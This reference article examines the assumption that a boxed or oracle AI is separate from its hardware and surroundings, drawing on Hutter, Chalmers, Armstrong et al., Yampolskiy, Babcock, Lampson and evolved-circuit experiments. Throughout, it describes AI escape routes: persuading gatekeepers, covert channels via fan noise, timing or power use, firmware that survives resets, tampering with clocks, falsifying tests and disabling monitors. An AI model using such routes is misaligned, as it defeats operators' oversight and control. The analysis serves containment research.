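# The Assumption That a Boxed or Oracle AI Is Separate from the Machine and World Around It

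## What is a boxed AI, and what does it mean to treat it as separate from its surroundings?

A boxed AI runs inside a "box" of physical and software barriers, which its operators put up to limit what it can affect and what it can learn. An oracle is an AI designed to act on the world only by answering questions. Researchers have discussed both as ways to get useful work out of a system that may be more capable than its makers and whose goals they cannot vouch for. LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "Oracle AI". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses the idea at length.

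The terms "boxed AI" and "oracle AI" overlap. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes boxing as stopping a system from affecting anything outside except by sending answers over a single output channel, and it calls a system boxed in this way an oracle. It still helps to distinguish the terms, because "box" refers to the barriers around a system and "oracle" refers to its job of answering questions. Operators could box a system that writes software, and a company could sell a question-answering system with no barriers around it.

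An AI is a physical process in a machine. The machine draws current, gives off heat, and stands in a building where people can open it up. Yet most proposals for a boxed or oracle AI are based on a picture of the AI as a mind that meets the world only at a few known points, where questions go in, answers come out, and nothing else passes. There is a separate literature on how much of the safety that people expect from a box or an oracle depends on this picture, and most of its terms come from the mathematics of learning agents.

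### The loop between agent and environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in the field's standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines the agent as whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment as everything outside the agent. At each step the agent receives some description of its situation and chooses an action. One step later it receives a new description and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run.

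A world-model is a system's internal description of how things work, which it uses to predict what will happen. A chess program's world-model covers only the board and the rules. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Some designs define utility as the sum of all future rewards, so the agent's only aim is to receive a large total. Others define utility by the state of the world itself, such as whether a vase is intact, regardless of what any signal indicates. The difference matters for boxed AIs because a reward is also a physical thing, a value stored in hardware.

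*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the loop as two Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. One machine is the agent, the other is the environment, and they share only two tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on the first tape and the environment reads it. The environment then writes an observation and a reward on the second tape, which the agent reads before the next cycle begins. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and Hutter makes these work tapes "mutually inaccessible".

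In this layout, the environment cannot read or overwrite the agent's calculations, and the agent can affect the environment only through the actions it writes on the tape. The environment does not change until an action appears there, so the agent loses nothing by taking longer to calculate. The people who run the agent are part of the environment. Hutter remarks that humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and that they want to be the ones who dictate what counts as good.

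The best-known formal agent of this kind is Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no computer can run exactly. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It favors shorter programs, giving one of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and picks the action with the highest expected total future reward. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and none describes a world that could alter AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call AIXI a Cartesian dualist. Its policy, the rule that turns a history into an action, is fixed, and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They repeat a common comparison to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is running the player.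 They also point out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses can contain a working copy of AIXI.

### The Cartesian boundary

The line between the two machines is the Cartesian boundary. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, defines it as a border that only sensory information and motor outputs can cross, in opposite directions.

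The name comes from René Descartes, who argued in the seventeenth century that mind and body are distinct substances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* explains that he meant each could exist without the other, not that they actually do. This left the problem of how they affect each other. Descartes located the mind's principal seat in the pineal gland, a small organ in the middle of the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes and the Pineal Gland*, he thought that impressions from both eyes and both ears had to unite somewhere before the soul considered them, and the gland was the only part of the brain he could find that was not double. The original dualism therefore also had something like a declared channel between mind and body. AI researchers borrow this layout but not the metaphysics, since nobody in this debate thinks that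 a program is made of immaterial stuff.

Arbital's example of a crossing between environment and agent is a psychedelic mushroom. The mushroom's colour, smell and taste reach a person as observations, which fits the two-machine layout. But its chemicals also reach the brain and change how the person thinks. The person can't weigh this change and reject it as they might an observation, because it alters the process that does the weighing. In Hutter's layout, the environment would have to write on the agent's work tape, which it has no means of doing. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* also gives the example of someone who drops an anvil on their own head. The anvil may cause a pain signal, but it also smashes the brain, so no further signals arrive. For a computer, the equivalent of the mushroom would be a fault that changes numbers in memory, and an anvil would smash the computer as it does the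 brain.

The two-machine model is still a reasonable simplification. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, notes that the standard model is implicitly dualistic and that a real agent will sit inside its environment, but uses the model anyway, as most work in the field does. Sutton and Barto say explicitly that they draw the line between agent and environment for convenience. They assign anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily to the environment, which puts a robot's motors and sensors outside the agent. They also treat the calculation of reward as external, even though it presumably happens inside the learner's body, because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. In one exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions begin at the steering wheel and pedals, the tyres, the muscles, or the choice of destination. Any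 of these might serve for designing a learning algorithm.

An engineer who models a robot's motors as part of the environment is choosing a modeling convention, and a poor choice loses some efficiency. Someone who relies on a box to contain an AI must make the stronger claim that nothing important actually crosses the line between the AI and its surroundings. The box's walls also surround the hardware, whereas the Cartesian boundary surrounds the computation. By Sutton and Barto's rule, the memory chips, power supply and cooling fan would generally be part of the environment, along with the walls.

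### Three claims inside one assumption

Treating a boxed AI or an oracle as separate from its surroundings means assuming three things. Writers on the subject usually discuss the boundary as a single idea, and the division into three is this reference's own way of sorting the arguments.

The closed-channels claim is that the system affects the world only through its declared outputs. In Hutter's layout, the agent has one output tape and no other way to reach the environment. The claim fails if there is a side channel, which is any route other than its declared outputs by which a computation affects or informs the world.

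Untouched computation is the claim that nothing in the world alters the system's program, memory or reward except through its declared inputs. The private work tape protects the agent in this way. The claim is false in both the mushroom and the anvil examples.

"No self-model" is the claim that the system does not represent its own hardware, its box or its outputs as causes in the world. The claim can be partly true of a system. AIXI has no hypothesis about the machine that runs it, but it chooses actions by predicting their effects, so it represents its outputs as causes. The claim is fully true of a simple weather model, which has variables for pressure and humidity but none for the people who will read the forecast and stay at home.

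Closed channels and untouched computation are claims about the world, and their truth doesn't depend on what the system's world-model contains. The claim that the system has no self-model is about what it believes, so it can hold while the other two fail. A pocket calculator has no representation of itself, but it still gives off heat and can still be ruined by water. A system could also have an accurate plan of its own circuit boards and the room around them while every barrier held. The claims also require different evidence. An engineer can use instruments to look for leaks and tampering, but finding out whether a system has a self-model means examining what it has learned.

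When all three claims fail, the system is what *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an embedded agent, a physical part of the environment it reasons about and acts on.

### A computer in a locked room

One example can illustrate all three claims. A computer with no network connection sits in a locked room. Cables run through the wall to a keyboard and a printer on a desk outside. A clerk types in a question, which today is how much electricity the city will use tomorrow. The computer calculates an answer, and the printer prints it. Later, when the correct answer is known, the clerk types in a grade, which serves as the computer's reward. The declared inputs are the typed questions and grades, and the declared output is the printed text.

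For this room, "closed channels" means that the computer affects the outside world only through the words it prints. Suppose it prints the same forecast on two nights, after running at full capacity on one and sitting almost idle on the other. If the claim holds, the two nights are the same for the rest of the world. The time the answer took, the noise of the fan and the reading on the electricity meter must carry no information that anybody could use.

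Even if closed channels holds, the forecast can still do harm, because the claim limits the number of routes out of the room but not the size of the effects. The clerk may phone the power company, which may start up another plant because of the forecast. Closed channels permits this because the effect comes through the declared output. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about boxes in general, noting that even a perfectly boxed AI can still affect the world through its answers.

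Untouched computation applies the same idea in the other direction, assuming that the surroundings affect the computer only through what the clerk types. If the clerk types the same words on two nights and the computer starts from the same state, it runs the same way both nights. Under this assumption, a heatwave, a dip in the mains voltage or a technician with a screwdriver doesn't change the program, the memory or the stored grades. A grade may change what the computer does next time, but only because the clerk typed it.

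The "no self-model" claim is about the forecast itself. To predict tomorrow's electricity demand, the computer needs some description of the city, including its weather, factories and trams. If the claim holds, that description leaves out the computer, which uses a little of the city's electricity. It also leaves out the printed forecast and the people at the power company who will act on it, so the computer predicts demand as though no forecast existed.

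Each claim can fail without the others failing. If a neighbour learns to tell when the computer is working hard from the flicker of the street lamp, closed channels has failed, but the computer's program and world-model are unchanged. If a cleaner with a key unplugs the computer to run a vacuum cleaner, untouched computation has failed, but what the computer represented about itself beforehand has not changed. And if the clerk types in a floor plan, explains that the computer is the box marked in the corner and asks how to keep the room cooler, the computer may well develop a self-model, even though nothing has reached it except through the keyboard.

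## What did the main containment proposals assume about the line between the AI and the world?

The people who proposed boxes and oracles relied on different parts of the assumption that an AI is separate from its surroundings. Few believed all of it, and several pointed out its weaknesses themselves.

### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, used a role-play to test a common reply to those risks, that people could keep a dangerous AI in a sealed computer and only talk to it. One person plays the AI, another plays a gatekeeper with the power to release it, and the two exchange typed messages. According to the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, the AI player wins by persuading the gatekeeper to open the box, and the gatekeeper wins by holding out until the time is up. Yudkowsky won his first two games as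 the AI. A wiki entry that quotes his rules, *AI-box experiment*, lists five games in all.

The rules of the AI-box game count persuasion as the only escape. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a tiny manufacturing device, or lets the AI send requests to web servers, a real AI could use either one to get loose, but the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper chooses to let it go. The game therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that all other channels are closed and the computation is untouched, and tests whether the box is safe even then. It doesn't assume that the system has no self-model, since the AI player knows about the box and spends the whole game arguing about it.

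The games are weak evidence about persuasion. Players generally keep the logs private, so outsiders can't see what changed a gatekeeper's mind, and a handful of games between volunteers can't show how often gatekeepers give in. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later called the experiments unscientific and said their protocol was designed to show confinement is impossible. In slides from a talk, Babcock, a co-author of two containment papers discussed below, lists a second person who won as the AI and argues that a superintelligence should do at least as well. The games provide no evidence about the hardware, because the rules exclude it.

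### A simulated world with no leaks

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter box for systems produced by an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which each AI system designs a more capable successor. He suggested creating these systems inside a virtual world, a simulated environment running on a computer. An AI there could act freely without acting directly on anything outside, and its makers could watch how it behaved before deciding whether to give it access to the real world.

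Chalmers called the ideal version a leakproof singularity ("singularity" is another name for the intelligence explosion). The laws of the simulated world would ensure that no action inside it could open a way out. One of his maxims was "no red pills", after the pill that people swallow to leave a simulation in the film *The Matrix*. He had sounded hopeful about the idea in a talk the year before. According to a blogger's account of the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he recommended simulated worlds as the safest route to superhuman AI because people could control the effects of the explosion.

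By 2010 David Chalmers had concluded that a truly leakproof singularity is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is useful only if it affects people, who must at least observe it. Once they do, information has left the virtual world and started to influence what they do. These observers can also connect the AI to the internet or give it a body. If it knows about them and can talk to them, it can tell them about the diseases it would cure if released. An AI far beyond human ability could work out which messages would persuade them to release it. It might not even need to talk to them, since a system that had read human texts could model its observers and behave, within its own world, in whatever way would lead them to let it out.

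Chalmers therefore added a second requirement, that information must not leak in. The makers should not communicate with the AI or give it any information about humans. They should also minimize design quirks and any other hints that the AI's world has designers. He conceded that some hints would remain, because people would have designed that world, and that a superintelligence might plan an escape merely because designers might exist.

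Chalmers's box thus depends mainly on "no self-model", and works for as long as the AI doesn't know that it is a program on somebody's computer and that its behaviour affects the people watching. He openly dropped the assumption that the channels were closed, and he expected that keeping the AI ignorant would also fail with a system far more capable than humans. He still recommended virtual worlds for early systems, which he thought people could probably observe for a while without losing control, and he judged this almost certainly safer than starting with robots. The computer running the simulation matters little in his argument, except that it limits how fast the AI can run. The leaks he describes go through the observers' minds or the design of the virtual world.

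### When a simulated mind would be right to think itself separate

There are two ways to put a mind in a virtual world. A simulation could include the physics of the mind's own brain in fine detail, but this takes enormous computing power. It takes less to have one program simulate a simple physical world while separate programs run the minds of its inhabitants. Many video games already work like this, with one set of code for falling objects and another for deciding what a character does next.

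Chalmers (1990), in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*, imagined intelligent beings evolving in a simulation that saves computation by running their minds separately from its physics. They study their surroundings and arrive at laws of physics. They find it plausible that the same laws govern their own thinking, but their thoughts follow a different program, on a computer that is nowhere in their world. If they look inside their heads, they find nothing there, and they have to conclude that they are some kind of non-material mind.

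In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his 2010 argument, Chalmers called this arrangement process dualism, because one kind of process governs the beings and another governs their environment. He agreed with the philosopher Richard Brown that it doesn't require the beings to be conscious. Process dualism is also close to Hutter's pair of machines with private work tapes.

The beings are right to think they are separate from their world if its physics can affect the programs that do their thinking only through their simulated senses. A simulated mushroom could then look and taste strange but couldn't drug anyone, and a simulated anvil could crush a being's head without disrupting its thinking. Untouched computation would be true of these minds with respect to the simulated world.

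A being in a simulated world might look inside its head, find it empty, and conclude that nothing physical could alter its thoughts. It would be right about every object it had ever seen but wrong about the real hardware, on which containment depends. The same computer may run both the physics and the minds, its operators can edit either, and a power cut stops everything.

Chalmers thought this layout would make an intelligence explosion less likely to start, because an AI that can't find its own thinking anywhere in its world will have trouble enhancing it unless the designers provide some special access. But the layout fits poorly with his advice to hide all signs of design. An empty head that controls a body is conspicuous, and a capable scientist inside the simulation could take it as evidence that the thinking happens somewhere else.

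### The oracle of Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom

People want to ask an oracle about their own world, so it can't stay as ignorant of that world as the inhabitants of a leakproof world would be. *Thinking inside the box* therefore looks for ways to control a system that knows a lot about the world and talks to people. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom make three assumptions about how its makers build it, all relevant to the boundary between the system and the world.

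The proposals assume that the oracle runs on a spatially limited substrate, meaning that its hardware and supporting software occupy a definite place, such as a single computer in a single room. Boxing depends on this assumption, because if an AI ran in pieces on thousands of rented machines, a box around any one of them would enclose only a fragment of it. The assumption makes it possible to try to close the AI's channels to the outside world, but it doesn't guarantee that they are closed, since a computer in a definite place can still have side channels.

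The proposals also assume that operators can shut the oracle down and reset it without damaging the hardware. A reset returns the system to an earlier state, erasing whatever it has learned or planned since. For this to work, every lasting change the system has made must be in the part that the operators restore. The system must not have left notes to itself in the outside world, and no part of the machine may keep an alteration that later changes the program. The first condition depends on closed channels and the second on untouched computation.

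Ordinary malicious software already breaks the second of these conditions. Babcock lists three examples. Jellyfish runs on a computer's graphics processor and survives a warm reboot (a restart without cutting the power). BadUSB rewrites the firmware of USB devices, their built-in low-level software, and uses it to reinstall malware on a computer after someone has removed it. IRATEMONK alters a hard disk's controller so that it occasionally adds code to programs as the computer reads them. Even after restoring every file on such a machine, an operator would restart it in an altered state, with no obvious sign that anything was wrong. None of the three involved an AI, but resetting a machine that had run one would involve the same hardware.

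The remaining assumption is that the oracle's background knowledge sits in a separate module that the system can read but not change. This lets the operators decide what the AI knows. They could include chemistry but leave out anything about the building, the staff or the computer, which would help keep the system from forming a self-model. The design requires a clean division between what a system knows and how it reasons. Today's large language models don't have one, because the same learned numbers store both their facts and their skills.

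The paper then describes methods of control to add to this architecture. It treats physical security as "reasonably easy", and here it relies most heavily on the assumption that the AI's channels to the outside are closed. If physical containment works, much of the remaining danger comes from people, because an oracle that can't escape by itself may still persuade someone to release it. Yudkowsky's game also assumes that physical containment works.

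Several of the precautions follow from that concern. Operators can limit the output, for example to a yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an argument aimed at the reader. This limit holds only if the AI has no other channel. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but if the AI can also choose whether the answer arrives after two seconds or three, it can send a second bit. Operators can also reset the oracle between questions, so that it doesn't build up a picture of the person asking or carry a plan from one conversation to the next. Or they can keep it in a virtual world, as Chalmers proposed, and give up any answers that require knowledge of the real world.

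Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a related paper from the same Oxford institute, calls oracles "not particularly safe", since people could fall into traps or come to depend on the oracle, but "strictly safer than general AIs". The comparison is plausible for the same system, which can do less inside a box than outside it. It is less clear for a whole research programme, because a team that trusts its box may build something it wouldn't otherwise have dared to.

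### A rule for staying inside the box

The same paper also considers rules, which are meant to limit what an AI tries to do, whereas walls limit what it can do. One of the simplest rules would be that the AI must stay inside its box. A human prisoner would understand this at once, but a programmer has to state it in terms that match something in the AI's world-model, and here Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom encounter the boundary problem.

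To obey the rule, the AI must understand where it is physically located, which is not obvious. A program is a pattern of charges in memory chips, and a copy may exist on a backup disk in another building. If the AI sends a colleague a file that would recreate it, someone must have decided beforehand whether that counts as leaving. Sutton and Barto could draw the line between agent and environment wherever it was convenient, but the rule needs one fixed line, and the AI must draw it in the same place as its makers.

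The box is also hard to define. Suppose its walls are made of lead. The paper points out that lead atoms consist of smaller particles. An AI with a good grasp of physics may describe the world entirely in terms of those particles or something more fundamental. Its makers would have to pick out "the lead wall" in a description that has no term for it. Their definition would also have to work however the AI's physics improved, and still apply if the wall gained a bolt or lost a flake of metal.

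A strict rule that nothing may leave the box doesn't work either, because stray electrons leave it all the time. The AI would unavoidably break the rule as soon as someone switched it on. So the rule has to permit some electrons and forbid others. But the signal in a copper cable is also a movement of electrons, and it differs from a harmless leak in what somebody at the other end can learn from it. A physical description alone can't capture that difference, so the makers would have to define communication, which is harder than defining a physical barrier.

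Time limits have a similar problem. A rule might require the AI to stop after an hour, but any clock that measures the hour is a physical device that can be tampered with, and the AI can keep running by slowing it down. In a real machine the counter is part of the environment, whereas the steps of the loop in a Cartesian model follow one another without a device to count them.

A rule about staying in the box requires the AI to have a self-model that represents its hardware, the walls and the clock, and how its own actions affect them. Withholding knowledge or using a virtual world keeps these things out of the AI's world-model. A team can't get the full benefit of both approaches, because the AI must know where it is to follow a rule about staying there, and that knowledge is much of what it would need to get around the rule. Later designs, including Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracles and a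 sealed-room proposal by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, avoid such rules by arranging rewards so that the system gains nothing from influencing the outside.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described the boundary problem clearly in 2012. They came across it while trying to define words for an AI, but didn't account for it when they assessed physical security, even though the stray electrons leave the box whether or not anyone has written a rule about them.

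### Containment as computer security

Computer security researchers already knew a large part of this as the confinement problem, which is how to guarantee that a program with access to confidential data doesn't leak it. Butler Lampson published a short note on it in 1973. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) set out a corresponding problem for AI and tried to make Chalmers's leakproof ideal precise. Chalmers welcomed the connection to Lampson.

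People who work on confinement don't assume that every channel is closed, since much of their job is finding undeclared ones. Yampolskiy's later essay *The AI containment problem* describes covert channels, which are routes for information that a system's designers didn't anticipate. For example, an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could send Morse code through the fan's noise.

Yampolskiy proposed limiting the declared channel to "safe questions". A question is safe if a human could eventually find the answer without the AI and if each possible answer is equally likely to be right. In his example, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. The AI can answer with a single bit. A truthful answer would save the scientist three years. A hostile AI could waste three years by naming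 the wrong cure, but the scientist would have run the same risk by tossing a coin. A group of experts would check each question beforehand, and only unintelligent programs that couldn't release the AI would interact with it directly.

The reasoning is sound for a single question if the experts have judged it correctly, but it weakens over many questions. Twenty answers give the AI twenty bits and a chance to steer a whole line of research through choices that each looked harmless. There would also be constant pressure to relax the rules, because few of the questions people most want to ask a superintelligence have two equally likely answers that people could have found themselves. Yampolskiy thought secure long-term confinement was unlikely to be possible and hoped the protocol would give researchers more time. He also held that nobody should ever release the AI, even if they had reason to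 think it was benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because he thought someone would probably build an unconfined system eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy focused on the computer running the AI rather than on conversations with it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. They worried that even testing such a system before using it could be dangerous. They defined a container for these tests as a computing environment that enforces certain invariants, conditions that must hold at all times. It runs only the code its operators want, in the places they want, and has no unexpected input or output channels. Its logs are accurate and its resets are secure.

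These conditions cover closed channels and untouched computation almost exactly, but as requirements that the builders have to meet and keep checking. The 2016 paper already acknowledges that hardware glitches and radio emissions could defeat a container, and that an air gap, meaning physical disconnection from all networks, is not enough.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) explains why an air gap is not enough. An air gap may keep an AI off the internet, but it doesn't stop the AI from falsifying its test results, disabling its monitors or modifying the hardware it runs on, none of which requires an outside connection. A lab could therefore close every channel perfectly and still release a dangerous system because the lab trusted test results that the system had altered.

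Babcock and colleagues also checked the security record of software that people might use to build a container. A sandbox is a program that restricts what other programs can do, and a virtual machine is a simulated computer running inside a real one. In every major sandbox and virtual machine they checked, critical vulnerabilities had been discovered within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. They saw no reason to think that any of these products could contain a smarter-than-human AI, or ever would. Machine learning makes containment harder because it depends on graphics chips, whose driver software is complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware.

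The guidelines also treat the system's knowledge of itself as a security matter. Manuals for its software and hardware would help an AI plan an attack, as would psychology books or personal details about the researchers. Operators control everything a contained AI learns from, so they have a better chance of keeping secrets from it than from an ordinary hacker. But Babcock and colleagues warn that an AI able to run experiments may work out its surroundings by itself, as humanity did. Withholding information also conflicts with teaching an AI what people value, since whatever it learns about human preferences could help it manipulate people.

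They describe two degrees of ignorance. In the moderate version, the AI interacts only with a virtual environment that holds as few clues as possible about the outside, so that it can't deduce that it is a particular piece of software in the world. They suggest that DeepMind's Atari-playing system arguably worked this way already. Its observations came from the game, while its computation took place outside the game, as with the beings in Chalmers's note.

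The stronger version puts all of the AI's computation inside the virtual world, along with its observations, actions and rewards. An AI that examined its own workings would then find a functioning mechanism instead of nothing. The designers would also need a theoretical guarantee that an AI that knew every detail of its virtual world couldn't work out anything important about the real one. Babcock and colleagues concede that such a guarantee may be unattainable. It would also cover only what the AI could learn, and a real computer, with the same wiring and firmware, would still have to run the simulation.

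They advise planning for barriers to fail. They recommend several layers of different kinds, so that one flaw doesn't open all of them, and detectors that shut the system down when it tries to get through a layer. Even then, they note, an AI might adjust its computation so that the graph of its power use carries a message to someone far away. They call containment a tool for testing and developing AI that is safe for other reasons, and say it is "not a long-term solution".

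## Do real computers affect the world only through their declared outputs?

The confinement problem began with ordinary commercial software. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, such as a household using a company's tax calculator. Confining the program means preventing it from transmitting information to any program except the one that called it. Leaks are harder to detect than calculation errors, which show up in the program's answers, because a leak usually leaves no trace.

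### Lampson's channels

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. A storage channel is anything the operating system keeps that the confined program can write and an outside program can read, such as a temporary file. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to have. His example is the bill for the program's services, which the program's owner must receive and whose exact amount could encode some of the customer's data. A covert channel is one that nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

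Covert channels arise because programs share resources. Two programs on the same computer compete for its processor and disks. When one works harder, the other slows down and can measure the slowdown. The pattern of one program's work therefore carries information to the other. Other activity on the computer makes this signal noisy, but Lampson noted that a suitable code can get information through reliably as long as one program has any effect on the other's performance. Such a channel may be very slow, but even one bit a second adds up to 86,400 bits a day, enough for about 1,800 words of plain text.

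The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program never calls another program. Lampson thought this impractical, since even reading input or taking turns on the processor involves the operating system. He proposed instead that the customer decide everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The operating system would enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. A customer who found this too burdensome could accept some leakage and limit its rate. The program must also keep no memory from one call to the next, much as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted operators to reset an oracle between questions.

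These measures work only for channels that somebody has identified. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system. A computer-checked proof of containment has the same limit, because it covers only the effects included in its model of the machine.

Lampson's program has an owner outside who knows what to look for. A boxed AI may have no such partner, and a signal that nobody can interpret conveys no information. But physical effects occur whether or not anyone interprets them, and they aren't limited to other programs on the same computer. Between them, *The AGI Containment Problem* and Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* explain that computers leak information through physical emissions and timing, and that disturbances from outside a program can alter its memory.

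It is not strictly true, then, that an ordinary computer affects the world only through its declared outputs, or that its surroundings never affect its computation. For a boxed AI, it matters whether the system would ever find and use these gaps. Two experiments with evolved circuits bear directly on this question.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

An evolutionary algorithm starts with random designs, scores them, and makes the next generation from altered copies of the better ones. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used one to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange. The chip had 4,096 cells in a square grid, each able to act as a simple logic gate. The experiment used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and 1,800 bits fully specified how those cells behaved and connected.

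The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or external components, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal within about five billionths of a second, while one wave of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

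A desktop computer ran the search on a population of 50 configurations. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The experiment took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone.

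This search was not constrained by the abstraction of digital logic, in which a designer treats each cell as a gate that outputs 0 or 1. Physically, the gate is a few transistors that amplify so strongly that the voltage soon settles at one extreme or the other. Designers follow rules, usually based on a clock, that give voltages time to settle, so they can ignore the values in between. Thompson did not enforce these rules. He scored each circuit on its output voltage, regardless of how the circuit produced it, so selection favored any circuit whose transistors happened to produce a better one. Halfway through the run, the circuits were producing waveforms that would have looked absurd to a digital designer.

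Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of the 100. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so a designer working from the circuit diagram would have deleted them. Yet holding them constant made the circuit work less well, and in one case much less well. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

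The finished circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C temperature range that occurred during the search. Outside this range, at 23.5°C and 43°C, its output was wrong a small fraction of the time. Temperature was not a declared input, but it changed the circuit's answers, so the computation was not isolated from its surroundings. Thompson also moved the final population to another region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent there, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

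The original figures show that the circuit depended on temperature and on the particular chip, but less than some later accounts suggest. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, the circuit worked only in the lab's specific temperature conditions and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one chip. Thompson hoped to reduce the dependence by testing each design on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures, so that selection would favor circuits that worked on all of them.

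### An oscillator search that produced a radio

In *The Evolved Radio* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe a similar search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it at a controlled rate. Thompson's circuit had suggested that an evolved circuit could instead get its timing from parasitic properties, the small unintended electrical effects in any real component. Layzell therefore tried to evolve an oscillator without capacitors. The board had ten transistors, which software-controlled switches could connect in any combination, and the target frequency was 25 kilohertz.

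An attached device sampled the frequency and strength of each circuit's output 20 times over two thousandths of a second. Randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise, to give the search a starting point. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target.

Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Their output was weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and that the waves were steady enough during the short test to earn a good score. The printed metal tracks on the board served as an aerial and led to an open switch, which provided the very high resistance that such a receiver needs at its input. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the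 output voltage also rose when someone's hand came close.

The experimenters had described the circuit as transistors and switches. They left out the computers in the room, which emitted radio waves, and the ability of the circuit's tracks to pick up those waves. The score measured a signal regardless of where it came from, so a circuit that received one could score as well as a circuit that generated one. The search therefore produced a circuit that used the radio waves as an undeclared input.

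Other evolved circuits depended on laboratory equipment. Some worked only with an oscilloscope attached, because it completed an electrical path to 0 volts. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering.

These solutions often carried over poorly to other hardware. When Bird and Layzell replaced an oscillator's transistors with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) also found that evolved oscillators were sensitive to temperature and to the particular piece of silicon. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter evolved an oscillator on a modern chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at a completely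 different frequency on the third. An oscillator they designed by hand worked on all four chips they tried, but ran about 6 percent faster on the fastest chip than on the slowest.

An AI that depended on a quirk of its training hardware might therefore lose the benefit when its operators moved it to a different machine inside a box. The operators couldn't rely on this, though, because Thompson's population contained a circuit that worked almost perfectly in its new location, and a system that kept learning in the box could adapt to the new machine.

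### Why the score has to depend on the hardware

In both experiments, the physical behaviour of the hardware affected the score. If Layzell had scored the circuits in a simulation that included transistors and switches but no radio waves, adding an aerial would not have changed a circuit's score. The search might still have produced an aerial by chance, but it would not have tended to keep or improve it.

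Bird and Layzell argue that this applies to simulations generally, because the programmer must specify beforehand how the surroundings can affect the circuit. A simulation of their oscillators included all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the real board, but the simulated circuits didn't oscillate. Programmers can add an effect once they know about it. For example, a circuit that needed the oscilloscope also worked in simulation when the model represented the oscilloscope as a resistance.

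A search inside a simulation can still exploit the simulation itself. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) gives an example. Neural networks normally alternate linear layers, which only multiply and add, with nonlinear steps. In exact arithmetic, a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. But computers use floating-point arithmetic, which represents numbers with limited precision, and this makes the layers slightly nonlinear. An evolutionary search found settings that used this nonlinearity to solve problems that a truly linear network cannot. The score depended on the numbers the computer actually calculated, so the search could exploit how the computer represented them, but not the processor's heat, which had no effect on the score.

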